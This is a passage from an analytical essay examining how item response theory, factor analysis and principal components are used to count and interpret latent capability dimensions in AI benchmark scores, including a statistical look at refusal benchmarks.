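The more practical problem is a shortage of test-takers. Human examinations often have thousands, whereas Fonseca Rivera and colleagues had 192 language models and more than 5,000 questions. With so few models, a question can separate them perfectly by chance, which makes its best-fitting discrimination infinite. A common approach is to estimate the questions' properties first, averaging over an assumed bell curve of abilities, and then to estimate each model's ability with those properties fixed. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues also added priors, which are assumptions that make extreme values unlikely. To test the priors, they split the models into two halves and selected the 25 questions that discriminated most in the first half. On AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, the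 selected questions kept 28% of their discrimination in the second half without priors and 68% with them.

### Local independence

Item response models, like the factor model, assume local independence. This means that among AI models with the same values of the latent variables, the answers to any two questions are uncorrelated.

A correlation between two questions can come entirely from differences in ability between models. For example, suppose half of all models are strong and have a 90% chance of getting each question right, while the other half are weak and have a 10% chance. Overall, half the models get each question right, so 25% would get both right if the answers were unrelated. Instead, 41% do, which gives a correlation of 0.64. Among the strong models alone, 81% get both right, which is 90% of 90%, so the correlation within that group is zero. The same holds for the weak models.

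Researchers can test this on real data by fitting the item response model and checking whether the AI models that did better than predicted on one question also tended to do better than predicted on another. Two questions about the same passage might well fail this test, because a model that misreads the passage gets both wrong.

Item response models predict local independence, which means that answers to different items are independent once we know the ability being measured. We should expect this if a common cause produced the answers and nothing else connected them. Similarly, once we know the temperature of a room, we can't use one thermometer's error to predict another's. A table that shows local independence is therefore some evidence for a common cause. A principal component involves no comparable prediction, because anyone can calculate one from any table, even a table of random numbers,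 and correlations left over afterwards don't count against it.

It isn't evidence for any particular cause, though. In the example, the strong models might reason better, be larger, or have been trained on a textbook that covers both questions. Any of these would produce the same 41%. Two item response models can also both assume that responses are independent once the latent variables are fixed, yet rank AI models' abilities differently. *Latency-Response Theory Model* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) found this when it compared a version that used only right and wrong answers with one that also used the length of each language model's written reasoning.

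The test is also uninformative without a limit on how complicated the latent variable may be. If the variable records a model's entire answer sheet, models with the same value give identical answers, so no correlation remains among them and every table of answers passes. A realist can therefore get some support from the finding that one or two numbers are enough, but not from the finding that some latent variable is enough.

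For a person, the 74% might mean how often they would answer correctly if asked the same question many times. Fonseca Rivera and colleagues ran their models at temperature zero, where a language model usually gives the same answer every time, so each model either gets the question right or doesn't. The 74% therefore has to mean that, of all the models with an ability of 1.2, about 74% get this question right. Curves fitted to such data can support modest realism at most, because they don't show an ability operating inside any single model.

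### One planning ability or two

If one latent variable leaves correlations unexplained, researchers can add another. *What We Talk About When We Talk About LLM Planning* (Huang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested whether language models have one planning ability or several. Eleven models from three families answered 1,040 questions covering eight planning tasks, such as working out which actions are possible now or whether a goal can be reached. The models answered directly, with written reasoning, or as agents that kept notes in files.

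These are the results for noncompensatory models with up to four abilities. Held-out error measures how badly a model predicts answers it wasn't fitted to. AIC and BIC measure fit to the data with a penalty for every additional parameter. Lower values are better for all three measures.

| Abilities | Held-out error | Held-out accuracy | AIC | BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.357 | 84.7% | 21,245 | 21,460 |
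| 2 | 0.325 | 86.1% | 20,978 | 21,408 |
| 3 | 0.321 | 86.2% | 22,824 | 23,468 |
| 4 | 0.319 | 86.3% | 24,773 | 25,632 |

The model with two abilities has the best AIC and BIC. Predictions keep improving up to four abilities, but the second accounts for 85% of the total reduction in error. Huang and colleagues choose two as the best balance between simplicity and prediction, which is reasonable, but someone who cared only about prediction would choose four.

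The first ability, "operational reasoning", covers local steps such as checking whether an action is possible. The second, "structural enumeration", covers questions about what can be reached. Larger models and written reasoning raised the first but hardly affected the second. The experiment changed how the same AI model worked, and only one score changed much, which is better evidence for two separate properties than a good fit is. However, even the strongest models failed the hardest structural enumeration questions. If models score near zero on those questions, a modest improvement in the ability might not show up.

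Huang and colleagues also conclude that strength in one ability can't fully offset weakness in the other, because a compensatory model with two abilities did hardly better than a model with one. This comparison is weaker than it looks, because the compensatory formula they give puts the same weight on both abilities in every question. Only the sum of the two abilities matters, and that sum is a single number, so the formula can't express anything that the one-ability model can't. A fair test would let the relative weight of the two abilities vary between questions.

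### The same questions in other languages

If a question measures mathematical ability, it should still do so after translation. Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested this in *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, using about a hundred language models and translated benchmarks of mathematical word problems (11 languages) and general knowledge (seven languages). They fitted item response models separately in each language and checked whether the questions kept their properties.

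Difficulty carried over moderately well between languages. In the one-parameter model, the average rank correlation between two languages was 0.50 for the word problems and 0.52 for the knowledge test. The correlation was as high as 0.72 between German and Russian on the word problems, but only 0.19 between French and Telugu. The guessing parameter's correlation averaged about 0.35. Discrimination hardly carried over, averaging about 0.10 on both benchmarks. Random error in the estimates doesn't seem to explain this, because Dhar and colleagues found strong agreement when they split the AI models into halves and fitted the response model to each half within one language.

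They also found that much of the instability comes from particular questions. Even after they allowed for some languages being harder overall, certain questions were noticeably harder or easier in translation. A realist can explain some of this and still hold that mathematical ability is real, since a word problem in Telugu also requires a model to read Telugu, and models differ a lot in how well they read it.

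The result for discrimination is harder to explain away. In a two-parameter model, discriminations are the weights in the sum that determines ability. If they change between languages, "ability" in Telugu is a different weighted sum from "ability" in French. The two sums may still rank AI models similarly, just as different weights could predict subtraction scores about equally well in Ruan and colleagues' data. A stable ranking therefore doesn't show that the two sums measure the same thing.

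### Questions that no model has answered

So far, every estimate of a question's difficulty has depended on models' answers to it, and a new question has no answers yet. Without the difficulty, knowing a model's ability doesn't help much in predicting whether it will succeed. For the model with ability 1.2 and a question with discrimination 1.5, the chance of success is 99% if the difficulty is −2 and 6% if it is 3.

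Researchers usually use the AUC to evaluate predictions of single answers. This is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received a higher predicted chance of being right than a randomly chosen wrong one. Random guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1.

One approach is to label each question with the abilities needed to answer it, which requires only the question's text. Difficulty and discrimination still need values, the simplest being a neutral default such as the middle of the scale. *Beyond Scores* (Zhang, Gong and colleagues, 2026) lists 35 mathematical abilities, from areas of knowledge such as algebra to processes such as multi-step problem solving. A language model labelled the questions and experts checked a sample. With 41 AI models, the AUC for unseen questions was 0.80 to 0.89 within a benchmark and 0.77 to 0.86 across benchmarks.

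These are good predictions, but they don't show that there are 35 abilities. Zhang and colleagues compared their ability estimates across benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.66 for the abilities with enough questions. But strong models tend to be strong at everything, so algebra estimates from one benchmark would probably also correlate with geometry estimates from another. The correlations would support separate abilities only if algebra estimates from one benchmark correlated better with algebra estimates from another than with geometry estimates.

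Another approach is to predict a question's properties from its wording. In *LLM Evaluation on Unseen Questions*, Shang, Tang and He (2026) turn each question into an embedding, a list of numbers that a language model calculates from the text so that similar texts get similar lists. A neural network then converts the embedding into the question's position on a few dimensions. They used 11 sets of questions. They trained the method on 80% of the questions in one set, then tested it on either the rest of that set or the questions in a different one.

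Shang and colleagues calculated an AUC for each question, which measures how well the method ranks the AI models, and an AUC for each AI model, which measures how well it ranks the questions. Both were high within a scenario. Across scenarios, the ranking of models sometimes carried over, but the AUC for ranking questions fell close to 0.5. They report the 90th percentile of each set of AUCs instead of the average, so even for the AI models on which the method worked relatively well, its ranking of questions was often close to chance. The method mostly transferred knowledge of which models are better, and little knowledge of what makes a question hard.

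They also compared their method with a regression that uses the same embeddings but has no small set of shared dimensions. Each ranked AI models better in some scenarios, so much of the predictive success may come from the text and not from the latent dimensions.

One approach is to rate questions for the demands they make. Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues (2025), in *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power*, wrote 18 scales for this, each running from 0 to "5 or above". Eleven cover cognitive demands such as logical reasoning, five cover areas of knowledge, and two cover how unusual and how long the task is. GPT-4o used the scales to rate 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, producing a dataset called ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"). Its ratings had an average correlation of 0.86 with those that five people agreed on.

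ADeLe defines an ability differently from ordinary item response models. A model's ability on a scale is the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time, counting only questions on which no other demand is higher. For instance, Llama-3.1-405B has an ability of 4.3 in knowledge of the natural sciences. This number depends only on the demand ratings and Llama's own answers, so adding other AI models to the study can't change it, whereas it can change an ability from an ordinary item response model. However, a weakness in another ability can still lower the number. If a question requires level 4 in natural science and level 3 in logic, and a model fails because of the logic, the failure still counts against its natural science ability.

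Zhou and colleagues present these profiles as explanations. Their example is a system with abilities of 1, 2, 4 and 2 facing a question with demands of 0, 4, 1 and 0. They predict that it will fail, and explain the failure by its second ability. Their main predictions come from a different procedure. For each of 15 language models, they trained a random forest, which combines many decision trees, to predict success from the 18 ratings and one more for how hard the answer is to guess. They compared it with a random forest that used embeddings of the question's words, and with a Llama model that they had fine-tuned to predict success from the text. These are the average AUCs, weighted towards the more accurate language models:

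| Predictor | Familiar tasks | New tasks | New benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Demand ratings | 0.84 | 0.81 | 0.75 |
| Word embeddings | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.48 |
| Fine-tuned Llama | 0.84 | 0.79 | 0.69 |

In Zhou and colleagues' study, the ratings had no advantage over the fine-tuned model on familiar tasks, but they were clearly better on new benchmarks, where the embeddings were no better than guessing. All of these AUCs measure how well a method ranks questions for a fixed AI model, the task on which Shang and colleagues' method performed close to chance across scenarios. The two studies used different data, but in both, question wording predicted difficulty poorly outside the original setting.

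GPT-4o rated the questions, and the ratings predicted its answers better than any other model's, with an AUC of 0.88 on familiar tasks. The ratings may partly reflect what is hard for GPT-4o in particular, though they predicted Llama-3.1-405B's answers almost as well, with an AUC of 0.87.

This is the strongest evidence so far that some descriptions of questions carry over to new benchmarks. It is less direct evidence about AI models' abilities, because the random forests don't use the ability profiles. They learn that a given model tends to fail on questions with certain ratings, which could be true whether or not the model has 18 corresponding abilities. Zhou and colleagues also report that six ratings predict about as well as the full set.

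### A latent "ability" to refuse

Fonseca Rivera and colleagues applied item response models to safety. Their eight benchmarks covered harmful requests, harmless requests that look harmful, and questions that invite false answers. They counted a safe response as correct, so θ measures a model's "ability" to respond safely. They then ran a factor analysis on the eight abilities of 134 models with complete data. Three factors, which they named refusal strictness, truthfulness and contextual harm, explained 77% of the variance.

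Refusal strictness fits the data very well. Models' abilities on HarmBench and SORRY-Bench, two benchmarks of harmful requests, have a correlation of 0.89. Both correlate negatively, between −0.67 and −0.77, with ability on OR-Bench-Hard, which rewards models for answering harmless requests. A program that refused every request would not be highly able in the ordinary sense, but it would have a very high ability on the first two benchmarks and a very low one on the third.

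The equation can't tell the difference because it has no information about what counts as success. If we score compliance as correct instead of refusal, the new probability is

1 − σ(a(θ − b)) = σ(a((−θ) − (−b)))

If we score compliance as 1 and refusal as 0, we get the same two-parameter model with the signs of ability and difficulty reversed. The "ability to refuse" becomes an "ability to comply" that fits exactly as well. Reversing the scores on mathematics questions would likewise produce an "ability to get the answer wrong". We call θ an ability when we already think that a high score takes ability, so the fit can't be our reason for thinking so.

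This example counts more against the word "ability" than against realism in general. Developers train models to refuse, and a tendency to refuse could well be a real property that affects behaviour on many requests. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (2026) treats propensities, meaning what a system tends to do, as something to measure separately from its capabilities. To show that a given dimension is a capability and not a propensity, a realist about latent abilities needs an argument from outside the item response model.

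The third factor's name may also be misleading. The factor rests on two benchmarks, AdvBench and Health-ORSC, which have a correlation of 0.58. They are the only two of the eight scored by string matching, which looks for set phrases in the response. The factor might reflect how models handle harm in context, as its name suggests, but it might also partly reflect how they phrase refusals.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

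The best-known use of an item response curve in AI doesn't involve single questions. The research organisation Epoch AI publishes a Capabilities Index that gives each AI model one number. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which applies the two-parameter curve to whole benchmarks:

score = σ(α(C − D))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is its slope. A model with C equal to D should score 50%. Ho and colleagues estimate GPT-5's capability at 2.65 and GPT-4o's at 1.77. On a hypothetical benchmark with a difficulty of 2 and a slope of 2, the formula predicts 79% for GPT-5 and 39% for GPT-4o.

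Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, which cover only about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. The fit can place two models that share no benchmark on the same scale if each shares one with a third model. Ho and colleagues fix the scale by setting the difficulty of WinoGrande to 0 and its slope to 1. The published index uses different units. *Frontier Lag* (2026) reports index scores of 130 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and 150 for GPT-5.

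The method resembles item response theory but uses less information, because it minimizes the squared error between predicted and actual average scores instead of modelling individual answers. The result therefore depends on how people group questions into benchmarks. Ho and colleagues point out that splitting one benchmark into two similar halves would in effect double its weight.

In cross-validation, a tenth of the scores were hidden at a time and the formula predicted them from the rest. The predictions explained 86% of the variance, with a root mean square error of about 10 percentage points. Benchmarks differ so much in difficulty that predicting each benchmark's average score would account for some of that 86%. The formula's S-shaped curve isn't essential, since a straight line cut off at 0% and 100% did slightly better, explaining 87%.

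Ho and colleagues also ran a harder test, predicting a measure that was not used to estimate capability. The evaluation organisation METR estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model completes half the time, with length measured by how long people take. Ho and colleagues fitted a line from capability to the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. It explained 85% of the variance, compared with 75% for a line based on the science benchmark GPQA Diamond and a median of 62% across the 18 single benchmarks with enough data. The mathematics benchmark FrontierMath reached 97%, but only about ten models had both scores. The capability estimate, which combines benchmarks, therefore predicts time horizons better than most single benchmarks do.

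Ho and colleagues say that capability obviously isn't one number and that they modeled it as one for simplicity. Their model's prediction errors support the first point. Claude models do better than predicted on the programming benchmark SWE-bench Verified and worse on GeoBench, which tests geography from images, while Gemini models do better than predicted on GeoBench. Correlated errors like these conflict with local independence, and Epoch's Greg Burnham found a similar pattern as the second component in a principal component analysis of nearly the same data.

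## How many dimensions there are, and whether they stay the same

Epoch's index gives each AI model one number, Zeng and Papailiopoulos find two dimensions in their table of scores, and Ruan and colleagues use three. If capability dimensions correspond to real abilities, researchers who test different models on different benchmarks should keep finding the same ones. Instrumentalists have no reason to expect this, because dimensions that summarize one table of scores well may not summarize another.

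The published counts are hard to compare directly, since researchers count dimensions in at least three ways.

### Three ways to count

The first way to count dimensions is to measure how much variance each principal component explains. If we rescale every benchmark's scores to have a variance of 1, the total variance equals the number of benchmarks, and a component's eigenvalue is the amount of variance it explains. With five benchmarks, a component with an eigenvalue of 4.5 explains 4.5/5 = 90% of the variance. Some researchers keep enough components to explain a round figure such as 90%. Others use the Kaiser criterion and keep every component with an eigenvalue above 1, since a smaller one explains less variance than a single benchmark contributes.

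The first component's share tells us little that we couldn't learn from the correlations. If every pair of K benchmarks has the same correlation r, then

share of the first component = r + (1 − r)/K

If four benchmarks all correlate with each other at 0.9, the first component explains 92.5% of the variance. A very large first component therefore mostly reflects a high average correlation. When all the correlations are positive, the first component must also have a positive weight on every benchmark. Finding a "general" component in a new table is therefore much the same as finding that its benchmarks all correlate positively, a pattern called the positive manifold.

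The second way, parallel analysis, accounts for chance. Even unrelated scores produce some components larger than others, especially when there are few models. The researcher shuffles each column of the table separately, which destroys any relation between benchmarks, and recalculates the eigenvalues. After thousands of shuffles, the researcher keeps only the components whose eigenvalues are larger than 95% of the corresponding eigenvalues from the shuffled tables.

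The third way is to hide some scores, predict them with one dimension, then two, then three, and choose the number of dimensions that gives the smallest error.

These methods can disagree about the same data. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, reports a table of nine models and six benchmarks whose first two eigenvalues are 3.73 and 1.49. The Kaiser criterion gives two dimensions, but parallel analysis gives one because the second eigenvalue is below 1.92, the threshold set by the shuffled tables. Explaining 90% of the variance would require at least three dimensions, because the first two components explain only 87%.

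Parallel analysis is biased against a second dimension when the first is very large. In Krakauer's table of five benchmarks, the first eigenvalue is 4.50, which leaves only 0.50 for the other four combined. The second eigenvalue had to exceed 1.48 to count, so it would have failed however the remaining 0.50 was divided.

The number of dimensions that minimizes prediction error may be lower than the number of abilities, because it depends on how many dimensions the data can support. In a table of 84 models and 133 benchmarks, each additional dimension means estimating another 84 + 133 = 217 numbers from the same scores. A third dimension could be real and still make predictions worse, because the data are too sparse to locate the models on it.

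The number of dimensions may also be higher than the number of abilities, because one ability can look like two dimensions. If three models have abilities of −2, 0 and 2, and two benchmarks follow the Rasch curve with difficulties of −2 and 2, the models score 50%, 88% and 98% on the easy benchmark and 2%, 12% and 50% on the hard one. Each model's scores depend on a single ability, but the two sets of scores have a correlation of only 0.80, because the largest gain is between the two weaker models on the easy benchmark and between the two stronger models on the hard one. The second principal component explains 10% of the variance even though there is no second ability. If we convert each percentage s to log(s/(100 − s)), which stretches both ends of the scale, the correlation becomes 1 and the second component disappears.

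### BenchPress

Zeng and Papailiopoulos made the most thorough count of dimensions. They collected scores for 188 models on 316 benchmarks, but only 7.6% of the model-benchmark pairs had a score. They merged near-duplicate versions of models and benchmarks, because otherwise one version would predict the other and the data would look simpler than it is. Then they kept only the models with at least 15 scores and the benchmarks with at least eight. This left the 84 models and 133 benchmarks described earlier, with scores for 23.3% of the pairs.

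To count the dimensions, they hid some of the known scores and filled in the table with an algorithm called Soft-Impute. It puts an initial estimate in each empty cell, finds the best approximation of the whole table with a fixed number of dimensions, replaces the estimates with values from that approximation, and repeats the last two steps until the estimates stop changing. The error on the hidden scores was lowest with two dimensions, on both the raw and the stretched scales.

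The result could have depended on sibling models from the same developer, so Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed the 17 newest models from the table and predicted each one from older models and two-thirds of its own scores. Two dimensions still predicted best on the stretched scale. On the raw scale, one, two and three dimensions did about equally well, so the evidence for exactly two is weaker in this harder test.

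They also looked for blocks of the table with no empty cells and calculated how much of the variance in each block one or two components explain.

| Benchmarks | Models | First component | First two together |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

Zeng and Papailiopoulos take these figures as support for two dimensions, since two always explain more than 90%. But in the first block, one dimension already explains more than 90%. The blocks with more benchmarks contain very few models, and six models can vary around their average in at most five dimensions, regardless of the number of benchmarks.

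BenchPress is the prediction method that they built on this result. It stretches the percentages, puts all benchmarks on a common scale and then predicts

score = overall level + model's offset + benchmark's offset + a₁u₁ + a₂u₂

where u₁ and u₂ are the model's two numbers and a₁ and a₂ are the benchmark's loadings. The last step converts the result back into a percentage. A model's offset records how far its known scores are above or below average, so it is a third number for each model. Soft-Impute, which supplied the count of two, has no offsets. BenchPress is therefore a two-dimensional correction to a model's average, and someone who counted all the numbers it uses per model would get three.

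Zeng and Papailiopoulos compared 84 combinations of prediction method and scale, and some methods with no shared dimensions matched BenchPress's median error of about 4.6 points. One such method predicts a benchmark from the few benchmarks most strongly correlated with it, though it could make a prediction for only 84% of the hidden scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos also gave GPT-5.5 the scores of five similar models and asked it to predict the missing score. Its median error was 4.7 points without the names of the models and benchmarks, and 3.5 points with them. Good predictions therefore don't require the two dimensions, which are a convenient way to use the correlations in the table.

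### How few scores are enough

If two dimensions determine most of a model's results, a few well-chosen benchmarks should be enough to predict the rest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos searched for these benchmarks by adding one at a time, always choosing the one that reduced the prediction error most. The first five were GPQA Diamond, Humanity's Last Exam, the Codeforces programming rating, MMLU-Pro and ARC-AGI-1. With these, the median error over all of a model's scores was 3.93 points. A cheaper set of five, which replaced three of them with two mathematics tests and a coding test, had an error of 4.55 points.

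The 3.93 figure somewhat understates the prediction error. Its calculation counts the five measured scores as predictions with zero error, and the average model has only 31 scores, so up to about a sixth of the scores counted as predictions may be measurements. The search for the five benchmarks also used the same table as the evaluation. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say the figure doesn't estimate how well the five benchmarks would work on other data.

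The same convention affects the date-limited test on 27 models described earlier. The median error was 9.20 points with one known score, 4.83 with five and 2.57 with ten. Some of these models had little more than 20 scores, so counting the ten known scores as zero errors lowers the median sharply even if the remaining predictions are no better. The improvement from one known score to five is more trustworthy because it involves far fewer zeros.

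For choosing between models, their order matters more than their exact scores. BenchPress ordered pairs of models correctly 92.1% of the time when their true scores on a benchmark differed by at least five points, and 83.8% of the time across all pairs whose true scores differed.

### Where prediction breaks down

The median error was 4.6 points, but the typical error for the hardest model to predict was about 40 times that for the easiest. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tested 16 possible reasons for these differences, some by comparing models or benchmarks and others by removing part of the data and predicting again.

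Benchmarks were harder to predict when models' scores on them varied widely, when few models had taken them, and when no other benchmark correlated with them at 0.85 or more. Weaker models and models without extended reasoning were also harder to predict. Predictions for a model were more accurate when many of its own scores were known and when at least one other model had a very similar profile. BenchPress can't reliably predict scores for a model that resembles no other model in the table.

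One result supports the idea of a general ability. Zeng and Papailiopoulos removed all the other benchmarks in the target's category, such as the other mathematics tests when predicting a mathematics test, and detected no change in the error. If mathematics depended mainly on its own separate ability, the error should have increased. The comparison covered 43 benchmarks and could have missed a small effect, but it suggests that whatever makes the scores predictable isn't mostly specific to a subject.

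BenchPress predicted the newest third of the models less accurately when it was fitted only on the oldest third than when it was fitted only on the middle third. This would be surprising if the structure had stayed exactly the same, unless the older models don't cover the range where the newer ones differ.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe the two dimensions as a property of their May 2026 table and say that a third may emerge. By their August 2026 update, the filtered table had grown to 129 models and 253 benchmarks, with 15% of the cells filled. They also report that BenchPress works on tables built from two independent collections of results, HELM and Every Eval Ever.

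### One large factor, and how large

Most of the other counts use smaller or more uniform sets of benchmarks. The 85% that researchers often quote for a general factor comes from *Unveiling the General Intelligence Factor in Language Models* (Ilić, 2023). Ilić analysed 1,232 models from the Open LLM Leaderboard, a public ranking of open models, using 22 tests, 19 of which were MMLU subjects. The average correlation between tests was 0.84, for which the formula above also gives a first component of 85%.

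The counting rules disagreed here too. Parallel analysis gave two factors, while the Kaiser criterion and two other rules gave one. Ilić chose one because the second factor correlated at 0.8 with the first and was the main influence on only one test, TruthfulQA. Adding it raised the explained variance only from 85.4% to 87%. These reasons are sensible, but the final count was still partly a judgment about which factors make sense.

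Ilić and Gignac, in *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (2024), found a smaller general factor, at 65.6%, although Zeng and Papailiopoulos credit this later study with the 85%. It used 12 tests and 591 models, which were left from 3,862 after removing those with very similar scores or names. The results hardly changed with 1,599 or 2,415 models, so these near-duplicates don't seem to create the general factor.

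Ilić and Gignac expected a general factor above four narrower ones from a leading theory of human intelligence: fluid reasoning, specialised knowledge, reading and writing, and quantitative knowledge. That model failed because it produced negative variances, which are impossible. Parallel analysis then suggested a single factor, but a one-factor model fitted poorly, scoring 0.81 on an index where they wanted at least 0.95. A two-factor model fitted little better.

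They eventually found an acceptable fit with one general factor, a narrower factor for knowledge and reading, and correlated errors for three pairs of tests. Each of those correlations is an exception to local independence. The general factor is large and very likely to turn up again in similar data, but they arrived at the full model after seeing the data. A rule for counting dimensions can therefore give an answer of one even when the one-factor model is false.

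The narrower factor also helps explain why 65.6% is so much lower than 85%. With 12 tests and an average correlation of 0.73, a first principal component would explain about 75% of the variance. In Ilić and Gignac's model, the narrower factor accounts for some of that variance.

Ilić and Gignac call the general factor "artificial general ability"; Krakauer wrongly reports the last word as "achievement". Gignac had argued earlier that language models may show achievement, meaning expertise acquired through training, and not intelligence, which requires success on new problems. Ilić and Gignac chose "ability" as the broader term and explicitly left open which of the two the models show, so their choice of word doesn't support the realists.

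### The counts side by side

Burnell and colleagues found three factors in the scores of 29 models on HELM, a broad set of language tasks. According to Zeng and Papailiopoulos, these were reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. Epoch AI's *Benchmark Scores = General Capability + Claudiness* describes Greg Burnham's principal component analysis. The analysis used the data behind the Capabilities Index, limited to benchmarks created in 2023 or later.

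| Study | Models | Tests | Method | Dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | Factor analysis | Three |
| Ilić | 1,232 | 22 | Factor analysis | One, explaining 85% |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | Factor model | One general (66%), one narrower |
| Ruan and colleagues | 77 | 8 | Principal components | Three, explaining 97% together |
| Epoch AI | Those with at least 8 scores | Part of a set of 39 | Principal components | One explaining about half, a second borderline |
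| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | Principal components | One, explaining 90% |
| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | Error on hidden scores | Two |

The largest first components come from sets of similar tests. Three of Ilić and Gignac's tests were groups of MMLU subjects whose scores correlated with one another at 0.98 or 0.99. The first component explains only about half the variance in Epoch's benchmarks, which include games, computer use and video. Adding a test that closely resembles those already in the table can make a general factor look larger, so the 85% figure doesn't measure the size of anything inside the models.

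A realist can reply that the size may vary as long as the dimension itself stays the same. Ilić tested this by repeatedly drawing 20 tests at random, splitting them into two groups of ten, and extracting a general factor from each group. The models' positions on the two factors had an average correlation of 0.99. This looks like a striking agreement between independent measurements, but the high correlations between tests almost guarantee it. If all 20 tests have a correlation of 0.84 with one another, the averages of the two groups have a correlation of

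(10 × 0.84)/(1 + 9 × 0.84) = 0.98

whatever the reason for the 0.84. The agreement confirms that the positive manifold extends across the leaderboard's tests. It provides no further evidence that a single ability is responsible.

The studies disagree about the smaller dimensions. Burnell and colleagues find a factor for comprehension, Ilić and Gignac find one for knowledge and reading, and Ruan and colleagues find a component for programming. Agreement on these dimensions would be more impressive than agreement on the largest, since the positive manifold doesn't guarantee it. Some of the disagreement may be superficial, because researchers can rotate a set of factors into a different set that makes exactly the same predictions. But rotation doesn't change the number of dimensions, so it can't explain disagreement about how many there are.

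### Claudiness

The second dimension in Epoch's data is the best candidate for one that appears in more than one study. It has large positive weights on agent tasks, such as office work in The Agent Company and operating a computer in OSWorld, and large negative weights on visual tests and the hardest tier of FrontierMath. Burnham first interpreted it as being good at agent tasks but bad at vision and mathematics. A colleague who saw it said, "it's Claude". The five highest models on this dimension are all Anthropic's Claude models and the five lowest are all OpenAI's, so Burnham named it "Claudiness".

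Zeng and Papailiopoulos have a similar second component. Four of its five highest models are Claude models, and competition mathematics is again at the opposite end. But the fifth is Meta's Llama 4 Maverick, and none of the four is newer than Claude Opus 4.1 from August 2025, although the table includes several later Claude models. Agent tasks that involve searching the web are on the same side as mathematics in their component, whereas agent tasks are on Claude's side in Epoch's. The tasks differ, so the results don't contradict each other, but skill at agent tasks can't explain both components.

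Zeng and Papailiopoulos also see a match with Ruan and colleagues, whose second component emphasises mathematics and coding and whose third reflects programming. The match with the second is doubtful, because competition mathematics and coding are at opposite ends in Zeng and Papailiopoulos's own data. They also calculated their second component after filling the empty cells with two-dimensional predictions, so more than three-quarters of the table behind it is estimated.

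Claudiness may reflect a difference between companies' priorities rather than an ability. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic is making its models this way on purpose, by concentrating on agents that write code. Such priorities affect scores, but they aren't properties of a model in the way that a latent ability is. If Anthropic started to invest in mathematics, or its competitors in computer use, the dimension could vanish from the next table without any ability having disappeared.

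Zeng and Papailiopoulos have a result that might seem to count against this. Removing all the models from the same company didn't make predictions significantly worse, and they infer that BenchPress relies on similar profiles rather than on who made the model. But the difference in percentage error was close to significant, with a p-value of 0.011 against their threshold of 0.01.

Epoch AI raises the same question about the first dimension by describing two possible worlds. In the "deep" world, a single ability governs performance on tasks that seem unrelated, so a developer who increases it improves everything. In the "contingent" world, many separate abilities each require their own work, and developers work on all of them because customers want models that can do everything. Benchmark scores would look much the same in both worlds. Claudiness is slight evidence for the contingent world,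 because excellence at agentic coding didn't automatically bring excellence at advanced mathematics. Burnham agrees that this evidence is weak and suggests that a benchmark of something unusual, which no developer has trained for, would be a better test. In the deep world, scores on it should follow the general dimension. Such a benchmark is hard to choose because outsiders don't know what developers have trained for.

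### The first component over time

If abilities are properties of AI systems, they could change when developers build the systems differently. Krakauer looked for such a change by dividing models into four periods and calculating the first component separately for each. These are the results for the benchmarks MMLU, GSM8K, MATH and HumanEval.

| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component |
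|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with o1 and the other reasoning models. Krakauer suggests that a second dimension then appears, separating models that search deeply for an answer from models that recall a lot. He interprets the whole sequence as the rise and fall of a general factor. While every developer was training larger models on more data in much the same way, their models improved at everything together, but developers later began to specialise.

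Krakauer acknowledges that four models are too few to support the last step. Parallel analysis isn't possible for a table that small, so he calls the second dimension a descriptive observation. The 64% also means little. In his results for the previous period, which had seven models and four benchmarks, one shuffled table in twenty had a first component of 64% or more, and chance would produce one more often with only four models. The last period is therefore compatible with a strong general factor, a weak one, or none.

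The earlier fall from 92% to 80% is based on more models, and adding a fifth benchmark, GPQA Diamond, gives a similar fall, from 92% to 77%, with seven models in each period. But reasoning models can't have caused this fall, because it happened before the first of them appeared. Krakauer also doesn't test whether the difference between the two periods could be due to which seven or eight models happened to be in each. His parallel analysis shows only that the first component in each period is larger than chance would produce.

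A test for change over time did give a significant result. Krakauer added models one by one in order of release and recalculated the first component at each step. He warns that successive steps share all but one of their models, which violates the test's usual assumptions. The first component also never explains less than 90% of the variance in this cumulative analysis. Newer models do better than older ones on all five benchmarks, so combining them keeps the correlations high. When he removed the steady upward trend from each benchmark, the first component's share of the variance for all the models together fell from 90% to 77%, the same figure as for the third period alone.

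Even a genuine fall in the first component's share of the variance wouldn't prove that abilities had separated. Suppose a single ability determines all four benchmark scores, apart from independent errors with a standard deviation of 1. If the models' abilities have a standard deviation of 3, any two benchmarks have a correlation of 9/(9 + 1) = 0.90 and the first component explains 92.5% of the variance. If abilities in the next group of models vary less, with a standard deviation of 1.64, the correlation drops to 2.7/(2.7 + 1) = 0.73 and the first component's share to 80%. These are almost exactly Krakauer's figures for the second and third periods, even though the same single ability determines the scores in both groups.

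Something like this may well have happened. Average scores on his five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the two periods, and models close to the maximum score have less room to differ.

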